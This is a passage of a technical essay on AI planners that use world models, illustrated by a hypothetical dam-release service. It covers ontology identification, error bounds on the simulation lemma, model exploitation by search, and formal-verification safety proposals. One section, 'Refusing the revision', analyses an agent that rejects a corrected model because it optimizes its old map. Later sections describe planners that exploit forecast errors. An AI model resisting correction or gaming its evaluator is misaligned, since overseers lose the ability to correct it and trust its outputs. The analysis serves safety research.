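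The agent can now treat "the home floods with the north cell" and "the home floods with the south cell" as separate hypotheses and assign a probability to each. At 50% each, the sluice scores −0.15, the same as under de Blanc's map, which counts each cell as half a flood. But the score now reflects uncertainty about where the home is, which a surveyor could remove. Under de Blanc's map, −0.15 is the value of the outcome itself, and finding the home would not change it.

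Some uncertainty of this kind can never be removed. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives an example with two hypotheses that predict exactly the same observations but call for opposite actions, so an agent could never learn from experience which to follow. The paper's remedy is to assign utility to states defined by their observable consequences. A state specifies what the agent would observe, and with what probability, for any actions it might take next. Two states that no experiment could tell apart therefore count as one.

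Every model of the environment implies such states, so the utility function applies to any new model without translation. Kosoy also proves that for every utility function of this kind, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of the utility of the experiment's starting state. The experiment may itself reduce utility. In her illustration, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look at them ruins them.

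This guarantee limits what the agent can prefer. It can't prefer one outcome to another if the difference could never affect what it observes. It would be indifferent to whether Wentworth's name was on the plaque once the spacecraft was out of reach. If it receives only a blank signal after being switched off, it can't care whether homes flood after that either, although Kosoy suggests some extensions that might allow it to. The designers also still have to convert a utility for homes into one of this kind. Kosoy sees no reason why de Blanc's map should produce one, and the more natural ways of extending a utility function from one model's states to all states usually have more than one solution.

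Sometimes the old variable carries over without any such choice. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about two agents also applies to one agent's old and new models, so under its conditions the new model's variables determine any old variable that is a natural latent. They raise the same question about science, where Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity. However, the theorem assumes that both models make the same predictions about the relevant parts of the world, and people often revise a model because its predictions were wrong. The theorem is therefore more useful when a revision reorganises a model than when it corrects its predictions.

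### Refusing the revision

A planner needs one of these rules only if it has a reason to adopt the new model. Suppose the service's only objective is to minimize the number of flooded homes according to the old map, which shows five farmhouses by the side channel where 60 homes now stand. If the service adopted a corrected map, it would recommend the early release, which floods 30 homes, instead of the side channel. That change would save 30 homes by the corrected map's count but flood 25 more by the old map's. A service that cares only about the old map's count therefore has no reason to consult the corrected one, and makes no mistake by its own standard when it refuses the correction.

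*Ontology identification* describes the extreme case of AIXI-atomic, a version of AIXI that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, its simplest available explanation is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It then tries to make diamond in the universe outside that computer. The article notes that an agent would behave the same way if it could believe in quantum universes but gave every outcome in them the same utility. A planner that accepts a new model without carrying its utilities over therefore does no better than one that can't accept it.

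Kosoy's scheme has a smaller risk of the same kind, because it excludes any hypothesis that does not fit the coarse model. If the designers wrote the 12 demolished cottages into that model as permanent buildings, the service would have to find an explanation other than demolition for photographs of empty grass.

A planner with a preference about the valley has to treat the two maps as rival descriptions of the same place. Suppose it thinks the new houses by the side channel are as likely to exist as not. Using the channel would then flood 32.5 homes on average, so the early release, which floods 30, is better. If a surveyor looked first, the service could use the channel if the houses didn't exist and release early if they did, flooding 17.5 homes on average. The survey would therefore spare 12.5 homes on average, which gives the planner a reason to find out whether its model is wrong.

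To do this calculation, the planner needs a utility for outcomes under both models before it knows which one is right. That is easy when both models list homes. If one lists homes and the other lists only depths, the planner needs a rule in advance for converting between them. De Blanc therefore expects programmers to specify the utility function in one model and have it translated into all the others before they switch the agent on.

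A planner could instead ask its designers whenever it is unsure how to carry its objective over. This is also difficult, according to *ontology identification*, because the planner has to find the designers in its new model before it can ask them. The dam service could ask the engineers what depth counts as flooded, but a model that contains only water depths has no variable for an engineer either.

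## The argument that an accurate model makes the objective one about reality

Suppose the engineers change the model safely, and the new one lists the right homes and forecasts them accurately. The service still computes its score from the model, but the schedule with the best forecast should be close to the best schedule for the valley. The difference between an objective about the model and one about the valley might then stop mattering.

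Kaelbling and colleagues' reply applies to a perfect model, which gives every plan its true score. No model of a valley will be perfect, so the argument must hold for a model that is only nearly accurate.

### From a good forecast to a good outcome

The argument has four premises:

1. The planner returns the plan whose predicted outcome scores highest.
2. The variables it scores have counterparts in the real world.
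3. For every plan it compares, the model score is within $e$ of the true score.
4. Someone carries out the plan.

It concludes that the real outcome will be nearly the best that any of the compared plans would have produced, judged by the objective applied to reality. "Nearly" here means within $2e$. To prove it, call the returned plan $\hat p$ and the plan with the best true score $p^*$. Then

$$V_W(\hat p)\;\ge\;V_M(\hat p)-e\;\ge\;V_M(p^*)-e\;\ge\;V_W(p^*)-2e$$

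By the accuracy premise, the model's score is at most $e$ too high for the returned plan, which gives the left step, and at most $e$ too low for the best plan, which gives the right step. The middle step holds because the planner returned $\hat p$, so no other plan had a higher model score.

At the dam, suppose the model is never wrong by more than 3 homes. Schedule A would really flood 20 homes and the model predicts 23. Schedule B would really flood 26 and the model also predicts 23. Because the predictions tie, the service may return B, which floods 6 more homes than A. The difference can't be larger than 6, because if B would really flood 27 homes, the model would predict at least 24 and the service would return A.

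In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) prove the same result for policies, which are plans that choose each action based on the current situation.

The loss is often much smaller than $2e$. If a model counts ten homes too many for every schedule, $e$ is 10, but the model still ranks the schedules correctly and the planner loses nothing. The loss is at most the amount by which the model overrates the returned plan plus the amount by which it underrates the best one. Errors on the other plans don't add to the loss, although nobody knows in advance which two plans will matter.

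An incomplete search raises the maximum loss. If the search stops at a schedule whose model score is 2 homes short of the best on the list, the maximum rises from 6 homes to 8. The loss is measured against the best schedule the service compared, so it leaves out any better schedule that never entered the search.

With an $e$ of 3, the service correctly orders any two schedules that really differ by more than 6 homes. Someone who observed only its proposals and the floods that followed would see it steer the valley towards dry homes, much as a service with a world-state preference would. But the proof concerns only which schedule is ranked first, and it would hold equally well for a printed table listing the same schedules. Whether such steering counts as a preference depends on how preference is defined.

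The conclusion is also only about what the variables stand for. With the old land register, the same proof shows that the service floods nearly as few registered plots as possible.

### How one-step errors grow with the length of the plan

In a rollout the model works from its own earlier predictions, so an error in the first hour can affect every hour after it. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how large the total error can become. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002. In the form that Lobel and Parr state, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and for every policy $\pi$ and starting state $s$

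$$|V^{\pi}_s-\hat V^{\pi}_s|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$V^{\pi}_s$ is the policy's real value and $\hat V^{\pi}_s$ is its value in the model. $\epsilon_R$ is the largest error in the expected reward of one step. $\epsilon_T$ is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states. The discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. $1/(1-\gamma)$ is effectively the length of the plan, about 100 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the error from wrong transitions grows with the square of this length, so wrong rewards matter much less.

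A storm has a last hour, so the version for a fixed number of steps $H$, without discounting, fits the dam better:

$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\epsilon_R H+\epsilon_T\,\frac{H(H-1)}{4}$$

The square of $H$ appears because an early mistake can affect the reward in every later hour. When the probabilities are off by $\epsilon_T$ in total, the model puts at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability on the wrong next states. A wrong next state can lose up to the full reward for all the remaining hours, and the number of remaining hours, summed over each hour of the storm, is $H(H-1)/2$.

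Let the service score each hour by the share of the valley's homes that are dry, so that a storm with no flooding scores 1 per hour. Assume it reads that share correctly from each state, which makes $\epsilon_R$ zero, and that every hour its model puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place, which makes $\epsilon_T$ 0.02. The largest possible errors are then:

| Length of plan | Highest possible score | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
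|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 24 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 48 hours | 48 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 96 hours | 96 | 45.6 | 34.1 |
| 240 hours | 240 | 286.8 | 149.0 |

Over 48 hours, the model's score could be wrong by nearly 10 dry hours per home. By the $2e$ bound, the returned schedule could then be about 19 dry hours per home worse than the best one. Doubling the length of a short plan roughly quadruples the error.

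In the bottom row, the original lemma's error bound is larger than the highest possible score. Lobel and Parr explain that this happens because the lemma adds another 1% of misplaced probability every hour, even after the total passes 100%. They instead track the overlap, the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. The overlap shrinks by at most 1% of its current size each hour, so it never drops below zero.

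The overlap also bounds the error in the engineers' original objective, the number of homes that flood at all. After 48 hours the overlap is at least $0.99^{48}$, or 62%, so the model may put up to 38% of the probability in the wrong place. If 300 homes are at risk, the expected count could be wrong by up to 38% of 300, about 115 homes. To guarantee an $e$ of at most 3 homes, the model could misplace only about 0.02% of the probability each hour, or one part in 4,800.

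These are worst cases, in which each hour's error pushes the score in the same direction. Lobel and Parr show that the worst case can happen, using an example where a good state lasts forever in reality but has a small chance of turning into a bad state at every step in the model. A dam model whose errors partly cancel would do better, and it could get the flood peak right while getting many individual hours wrong. Because no proof can tighten the bound, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that any improvement has to come from changing what the model is trained to minimise.

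### Accurate about which plans and which variables

The argument assumes that the model is accurate for every plan the planner compares, but the model learns from records of how people have run the dam so far. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma for this situation. It replaces the worst one-step error with an average over the data and adds a term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that produced the data. If the engineers have never opened more than half the gates at once, their records contain little evidence about a schedule that opens them all, and the added term is large.

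A model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about the schedule the service chooses. Suppose the service compares 10,000 schedules, and its model is off by 1 home on all of them except the side channel, where it predicts 5 flooded homes and 60 would flood. The average error is only 1.005 homes, but the service returns the side channel because 5 is the lowest prediction, and about 30 more homes flood than under the early release. More records of ordinary storms could reduce the average error to almost zero without reducing the error of 55.

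The premise also requires less than one might expect. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. The dam's model can be very inaccurate about fish, traffic and the price of electricity, as long as none of these affects which homes flood.

The argument requires a model that is accurate about the variables in the score, but training usually rewards accuracy about sensor readings. Imagine two models of a terrace of 40 homes by a river. The first predicts the river gauge to within a centimetre but places the doorsteps half a metre too high. The second is off by as much as ten centimetres at the gauge but has the doorsteps right. If a schedule would bring the river 20 centimetres above the doorsteps, the first model predicts no flooded homes and the second predicts 40. Someone choosing between them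 by accuracy at the gauge would pick the first and miss the flood. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) argues more generally that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, since errors can also enter when a system evaluates plans, carries them out or updates itself afterwards.

So a model can be accurate in the usual sense while $e$ is large. The argument needs $e$ to be small for the plans the search finds, when measured on homes, and ordinary tests of a forecasting model don't measure that.

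### Plans that people carry out

The service can't open the gates, but the argument doesn't depend on that ability. If the engineers always carry out its top-ranked schedule, the real outcome depends on its ranking as much as it would if the service operated the gates itself.

If the engineers only partly trust the planner, a weaker version of the conclusion still holds. Suppose they carry out its top schedule nine times in ten and otherwise use a routine release that floods 20 more homes than the best schedule would. With $e$ = 3, the top schedule floods at most 2$e$ = 6 more homes than the best one, so the average loss is at most 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.4 homes.

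The engineers might instead read down the ranked list and carry out the first schedule they find acceptable. The proof still works if "best" means the best of the schedules they would accept, because the one they choose has the highest model score among those. Their veto can even help, since an engineer who has driven past the new estate would reject any schedule that uses the side channel, and the model's worst error would then do no damage. The more the engineers defer to the service, the more reliably its ranking determines what happens, but the less likely they are to catch schedules on which its model is badly wrong.

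People's actions also affect the outcome. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a model meant to guard against the harmful consequences of AI has to include the human social world, because the consequences fall on people as much as on physical things. Suppose a schedule depends on 20 households putting out sandbags when the warning arrives, and only half of them do. Ten extra homes flood even though the model predicted the water levels exactly, and those homes belong in $e$ like any other error.

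### What success over many goals requires

The argument so far is that an accurate model leads to good outcomes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result in the other direction. An agent that does well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings, whether or not anyone built one into it.

They assume a finite environment that the agent observes completely, in which it can get from any state to any other and the rules never change. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has a failure rate $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, one can then work out every transition probability $P$ to within

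$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence the agent can handle.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of either-or choices. At the dam, an old sluice might jam with an unknown probability each time it opens. The engineers tell the agent either to press one button and then open the sluice 100 times with at most $k$ jams, or to press another button and then open it 100 times with more than $k$ jams. The agent can't change how often the sluice jams, so the best it can do is press the button for the more likely result. If it switches from one button to the other when $k$ is about 10, its choices imply a jam probability of about 10%.

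With a failure rate of 10% and 101 sub-goals, the formula estimates a transition probability of 10% to within about 4.5 percentage points, and with 10,001 sub-goals, to within about 0.45 points. Rare events are harder to estimate. If a spillway failure has a probability of one in a thousand, 101 sub-goals give a margin of about 0.47 points, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent could treat the failure as impossible and still meet the standard. Richens and colleagues note that competent agents need not learn such transitions, which for a dam are among the ones that matter most.

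They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumption behind the theorem. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues show that an agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal at all its next-step goals while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. A rule that opens a gate whenever the reservoir rises above a set level may work well for years without a model. The theorem does not apply to the dam service, whose single objective is too narrow, but the service has a model anyway because its designers gave it one. The theorem matters more for a system that is trained to carry out whatever the engineers ask and has no model in its design.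 If such a system succeeds at many kinds of long tasks, something close to the accuracy premise holds for it, at least for common events.

This still doesn't show that such a system's objective is about the valley. The theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it doesn't show what the agent uses the model for. An accurate model is equally useful for any objective, so a system whose objective was to flood homes would need the same model.

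They also consider an agent that does well by the standards of its own model. The same method then recovers the agent's model, whether or not that model is accurate. If the dam service were asked to bet on the side channel, its bets would show that its model has five farmhouses there.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and observe only part of their world, provided the failure rate is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern real states and the agent can achieve them by moving about at random, with no time limit. The agent needs knowledge only for its first action, when it has to know which of the two goals is more likely. It may succeed without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes adds that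 a time penalty might make the theorem false.

The result fails if the goals concern observations. In a world where every state produces the same observation, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states. So skill at reducing flood reports is much weaker evidence of an accurate model of the valley than skill at keeping homes dry would be.

### Proofs about a plan

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an engineering method based on the accuracy argument. An AI system would have a world model, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. For the dam, the specification might be that a schedule has at most a 1% chance of flooding more than 50 homes. The engineers would accept only schedules that came with a proof.

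The verifier can check the finished schedule and ignore the software that produced it. This avoids a common objection to formal proof in AI, made in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that neural networks are far too large for anyone to prove useful things about them. But the proof still applies only to the modelled valley. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple estimate of how much this weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a 48-hour schedule and a 1% chance of error each hour, that lower bound is 62%, the same figure as the overlap above.

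A model that makes poor forecasts can still support a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to over-approximate where possible, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't. Suppose the model predicts only that the early release will flood between 20 and 45 homes, and that the side channel will flood between 5 and 90. Only the early release meets a limit of 50. If the ranges are wide enough to contain the true numbers, the early release is safe, however vague the forecast. The ranges don't show which acceptable schedule is best, and ranges that are too wide would rule out every schedule. A model that omits the new estate would give too narrow a range for the side channel, and no proof would reveal the omission.

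Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have checked in full rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. At the top level, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that biology, chemistry and physics lack complete sets of rules, and that even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. The lack of accurate data is a serious problem for the dam, because the service has to infer how wet the hills are at the start of a storm. The 62% above is based on the assumption that the model starts from the right state.

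Dalrymple and colleagues answered a similar objection. They want the model to represent its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is unreliable. They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, that would show accurate models are possible. They point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that writing a model at least makes them explicit.

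The last reply is right, and it is useful in practice because an engineer can read a list of homes and notice that the caravan park is missing. The reply about dangerous AI is weaker than it looks. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from a capable agent and using it to check the agent's plans, but they have tried the extraction only in a world of 20 states. A safety proof also depends most on rare disasters, which a capable agent may not have learned about.

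Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme along these lines, called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, its theorists are to develop ways to model many kinds of application and "soundly over approximate" them. The more recent *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes a planned open-source toolkit with which fleets of AI agents could produce formally verified work much faster. Producing proofs faster would let the engineers check every schedule the service proposes, but it would not show whether the formal model has left out a street.

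*Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes two criticisms of the approach. First, if every model the agent could use is wrong, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic in reality. Second, verifying one policy against one model doesn't cover what happens as the agent keeps learning. The agent may settle into a stable pattern of bad behaviour that the checks don't correct. The silted gauge at the dam could produce such a pattern, in which every slow release has a valid proof based on the model in use that week.

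## When a more accurate model does not bring the objective closer to reality

The accuracy argument holds only if the forecasts are close to the truth for the schedules the search returns. But a schedule can have a low forecast of flooded homes because it would protect the town or because the model is wrong about it, and a search for the lowest forecast selects for both. The more schedules the service compares, the more likely it is to choose one because of a forecast error.

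### The best of a thousand forecasts

Suppose 1,000 schedules would each really flood 20 homes. The model's forecasts are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 homes. The lowest of the 1,000 forecasts will be about 4 homes. The service returns that schedule, so the engineers expect 4 homes to flood when 20 actually will.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, describe this effect in planners that use learned world models, and call it by its name in decision analysis, the optimizer's curse. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and $N$ options that hardly differ in reality, the best one looks better than it is by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. That gives 18.6 homes here, a little more than the exact figure of about 16. The gap widens with the search even if the model stays the same:

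| Schedules compared | Lowest forecast, on average | Homes that really flood |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.3 | 20 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 20 |

The 2$e$ bound still holds because $e$ is the largest error on the list, not the typical one. With 1,000 schedules, the largest error is about 16 homes, even though the model's forecasts are usually within 5. Jia and colleagues prove a version for random errors, in which the chosen plan is on average at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ worse than the best one. They assume that the list of plans is fixed in advance and that the errors don't depend on how good the plans are.

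In the table only the forecast gets worse, since every schedule floods 20 homes. A wider search can also worsen the outcome if the model is less accurate about bad schedules than about good ones. Suppose the service has 100 ordinary schedules that would each flood 20 homes, and its forecasts for them have errors with a standard deviation of 1. It also has some unusual schedules that would each flood 40 homes, with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest forecast for an ordinary schedule is about 17.5 homes. With 10 unusual schedules, the lowest forecast among them is about 25, so the service usually returns an ordinary schedule. With 1,000 unusual schedules, the lowest is about 8, and the service almost always returns a schedule that floods 40 homes.

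The service could discount its forecasts if it had an estimate of their error. If unusual schedules actually flood 40 homes on average, with a standard deviation of 5, Bayes' rule gives each forecast a weight of 25/(25 + 100), or one fifth. A forecast of 8 homes then becomes an estimate of about 34, and the service would choose the ordinary schedule. But this correction requires knowing how unusual schedules tend to turn out, and the engineers have few records of them.

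Better prediction fixes this kind of failure, but only if the predictions improve for the schedules that the search selects. Halving the errors halves the gap, while searching ten times as many schedules widens it by only three to five homes.

### Errors where the search goes

Model exploitation means choosing a plan because errors in the model's forecast raise the plan's score. The midnight release was different because the planner exploited an evaluator that misjudged a correct forecast of the water.

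Jia and colleagues looked for such failures in simulated robots that plan from camera images. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an encoding, and a learned predictor forecasts how the encoding will change under a sequence of actions. The planner tries to minimize the squared distance between the final forecast and the encoding of a goal image. It searches with the cross-entropy method, which draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 10 with the smallest distance, and draws 300 more that resemble them. Over 30 rounds, it scores 9,000 sequences.

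A planner of this type can fail because it never tried a good plan, or because its cost ranked a bad plan above a good one. Jia and colleagues told these apart by scoring a solution they knew would work. The planner failed 20 of 64 tasks that involved pushing a T-shaped block into position. In 17 of those failures, the known solution had a lower cost than all 900 recorded candidates, so the planner would have chosen it if the search had included it.

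Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks such as opening doors, gave the opposite result. The known solution never had a lower cost than the planner's own candidates. When Jia and colleagues calculated the cost from the real final image instead of the predicted one, it ranked a successful outcome above a failed one about 94% of the time. With predicted images it did so 54% of the time, where chance would be 50%. In one task the model predicted that the door would open, but the real door stopped halfway.

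These measurements suggest the model's errors as the likely cause of the failures on Meta-World, and two further tests support that. A search four times as large improved real outcomes only in the environments where the planner had been failing to find good plans, and the improvement was clear for only one of the two models tested. Jia and colleagues stored the block-pushing models at lower numerical precision, which made their predictions worse and changed nothing else. The block-pushing failures then also became cases where the cost function ranked a bad plan above a better one.

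They also tried leaving the model out. From recorded demonstrations they retrieved the 30 action sequences whose start and end best matched the robot's current and goal positions, and had the robot carry out their average. This solved 127 of 168 new Meta-World tasks, compared with at most 87 when they used the model to choose among retrieved sequences. At the dam, this would mean averaging the releases that worked in similar storms. It avoids the model's mistakes, but it can't find a schedule much better than the ones people have already used.

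Some planners calculate how the predicted cost would change with each action and adjust the actions step by step to lower it, instead of sampling candidates. *CriticJEPA* (2026) tested such a planner on a simulated robot in a maze, starting from 720 saved situations. Up to 90 rounds of adjustment mainly improved the model's score and had much less effect on where the robot ended up. An adjustment can lower the predicted cost by finding better actions or by finding actions for which the model's predictions are too optimistic, and the calculation doesn't distinguish between the two.

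One way to correct the model errors that a planner exploits is to run the planner and retrain the model on what really happened. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a planner entirely inside a frozen world model, on tasks that included picking up a cube with a robot arm. In the planner's failures, the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grip had missed. They retrained the model on the planner's rollouts, then retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another. False grasps became much rarer but did not disappear, and Sommer and Schilling could not say when the problem would return.

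This repair is harmless with a simulated cube, but the dam's engineers would learn about the housing estate by flooding it. They could instead send a surveyor to every area that the service's top schedules would flood, using the search to find where the map most needs checking.

The service could also require stronger evidence before it replaces a familiar schedule. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, apply such a test to a robot that has both a learned policy, which picks actions quickly, and a planner that searches for better ones. After the search, the system simulates the proposed plan and the policy's sequence of actions four more times each, with fresh random variation. The robot follows the plan only if the plan's average predicted return exceeds the policy's by more than twice the standard deviation of the policy's four results. Tran and Yu use disagreement between candidate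 plans only to encourage exploration, not in this test.

Imagining the plan again matters because the search selected it for its high score. If the errors in the 1,000-schedule example came from simulating each schedule against a few random storms, new storms would correct the winning schedule's forecast to about 20 homes. If the error came from the map, new storms would repeat it. The side channel would flood five farmhouses in every imagined storm, with almost no variation, so the plan would easily pass the test. Tran and Yu acknowledge that their test doesn't detect a bias that all the imagined rollouts share.

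On three tasks that need precise handling, robots trained with the test succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 32% for robots trained with the same planner but no test. The robots planned only during training, so these figures measure the learned policy's performance. Tran and Yu also restored saved situations and ran both the plan and the policy from each one. The plan did better in about 24% of cases where its predicted advantage was weakest and 42% of cases in the tenth where it was strongest. The test therefore picked out better plans, but even in that top tenth, most plans did not beat the policy.

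A wider search can also help. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), it raised success with the score unchanged. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned predictor with the environment's true dynamics and left the search as it was. The planner barely improved, and on one task it did worse, because it still didn't find the good plans. An engineer therefore can't tell from a bad schedule alone whether the service needs a better model or more time to search.

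### A score that misreads a good model

In the Meta-World experiment, the score worked on real outcomes but failed on predicted ones. Conversely, a model may forecast well and contain everything the planner needs, while the rule that scores its states ranks them badly.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found a clear case in TwoRoom, a simulated arena divided across the middle by a wall with a door. The agent must reach a position shown in an image. Its model predicts encodings, each made up of 192 numbers, and the planner minimises the squared distance between the predicted encoding and the goal's. The agent reached 94% of goals 25 steps away and 26% of goals 100 steps away.

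The planner was limited by its score, which depended on distances between encodings, rather than by the model's predictions. The model's error 75 steps ahead was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing had moved, and the planner never looked more than 25 steps ahead. Singh compared distances between encodings with real distances in the arena for 7,140 pairs of positions. The distance between encodings rose with real distance at first, levelled off at a real distance of about 80 units, and fell slightly beyond about 120. A planner far from its goal could therefore improve its score by moving farther away. In 26 of 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it had started.

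The encodings did contain the agent's position. A linear formula, fitted to 350 examples and tested on 150 others, recovered it to within about 1.7 units. When Singh scored plans by the distance between these recovered positions, with the model unchanged, success on the distant goals rose from 26% to 88%. Success reached 98% with a score trained to estimate the number of steps between two images. This score measured distance in space less accurately than the recovered positions did, but it was about 24% higher when the wall had to be crossed, whereas the original score was 4% lower.

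Singh then compared four versions of the model. The better the distances between encodings tracked real distances, the more distant goals the planner reached, in exactly that order:

| Model version | Error one step ahead | Rank correlation between the two distances | Distant goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 | 0.829 | 0.872 | 80% |
| Run 0 | not given | 0.846 | 66% |
| Phase 2 | 0.116 | 0.445 | 26% |
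| Original authors' release | 0.410 | 0.423 | 14% |

Singh also writes that success falls as prediction accuracy rises across the four versions. However, the table gives an error for only three of them, and although the least accurate of these did best, the most accurate came second. Each version was trained only once, and several settings differ between them. The comparison does show that choosing a model by its prediction error can select one that is bad for planning.

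Sommer and Schilling prove that accuracy alone can't guarantee a good distance score. Suppose the dam's model stores the river and reservoir levels, and the service scores a schedule by how close both end up to their targets. One schedule leaves the river 2 metres too high and the reservoir on target, while another leaves the river on target and the reservoir 5 metres too low. With both levels in metres, the distances are 2 and 5, so the first schedule scores better. If the model makes the same forecasts but stores the river level in centimetres, the distances are 200 and 5, so the second schedule scores better.

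Their proof works for any exact model. Write $E(s)$ for the encoding of state $s$, and $h(z,a)$ for the encoding that the model predicts after action $a$ from encoding $z$. The model is exact if $h(E(s),a) = E(T(s,a))$, where $T(s,a)$ is the state that really follows. For any invertible matrix $A$, define a new model by

$$E_A(s)=A\,E(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_A(z,a)=A\,h(A^{-1}z,a)$$

Then $h_A(E_A(s),a) = A\,h(E(s),a) = A\,E(T(s,a)) = E_A(T(s,a))$, so the new model is also exact. But $A$ can stretch some directions and not others. If two goals lie in different directions from the present state, a suitable choice of $A$ can make either one nearer than the other by an arbitrarily large factor. Sommer and Schilling point out that distance can still be a good score in some cases, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that it is.

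In Sommer and Schilling's TwoRoom experiments, with goals 100 steps away, replacing the distance score with a learned estimate of the remaining steps raised the cross-entropy planner's success from 13.3% to 73.0% on one world model. On another model, the same change took success from 52.0% to 49.3%. Their own planner reached 94.0% on that second model using the same learned score, which suggests that the cross-entropy planner's search was limiting its success. On a task with a two-jointed arm, the cross-entropy planner did better with the plain distance score than with the learned one.

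A score that measures closeness to a goal can also fail when the plan has to move away from the goal first. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the hand and objects closest to a target. It succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead and in 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40% of the twenty-step episodes, so perfect prediction barely helped at that distance. A predictor 81 times larger also forecast better, but it did not extend the distance at which the planner could rank actions reliably.

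A dam service could fail in the same way if it forecasts five hours ahead and scores a schedule by how close the river ends up to its normal level. Two days before a storm, lowering the reservoir would put the river 50 centimetres above normal, while doing nothing would leave it where it is. Even with a perfect five-hour forecast, the service would keep recommending that the engineers do nothing until the storm arrived and the reservoir was full. Forecasting to the end of the storm would change the recommendation, and so would counting flooded homes over the whole storm instead of measuring the river every five hours.

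### Models trained to predict only the score

If the problem comes from adding a score to a model trained for another purpose, designers can train the model on the score instead, an idea that predates these experiments. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced the game-playing program MuZero, argues that training a representation, then a model, then a planner leaves no way to fit the representation and model to the planner's needs. It credits an earlier system, the predictron, with the first models trained on the score, which predicted value but did not include actions.

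MuZero encodes the current game position as a hidden state. From a hidden state and a move, it predicts the next hidden state and the reward. From each hidden state, it also predicts the value (the reward still to come) and the moves that a search would favour. During training, it compares these predictions with real games and with the results of its own searches. MuZero never has to reproduce the next screen or board, so the hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't affect the predicted quantities.

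Christopher Grimm and colleagues later gave the idea a precise form, the value equivalence principle. It applies to a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a value to each state. A model is value-equivalent for these sets if, for every pairing of a policy with a function, it correctly predicts the rewards over the next few steps plus the value of the state reached. Two dam models with entirely different variables could both qualify if they always gave the right expected number of flooded homes. The principle is close to the accuracy premise itself, since it requires a model to produce correct scores but not to represent the valley correctly.

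He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how far a trained MuZero meets this standard. They trained 30 agents on each of two small control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a policy with the actual rewards. The model became less accurate as the policy moved further from the ones that had gathered its training data. This limits how much a planner can use the model to improve the agent's policy, because a better policy has to differ from the past ones.

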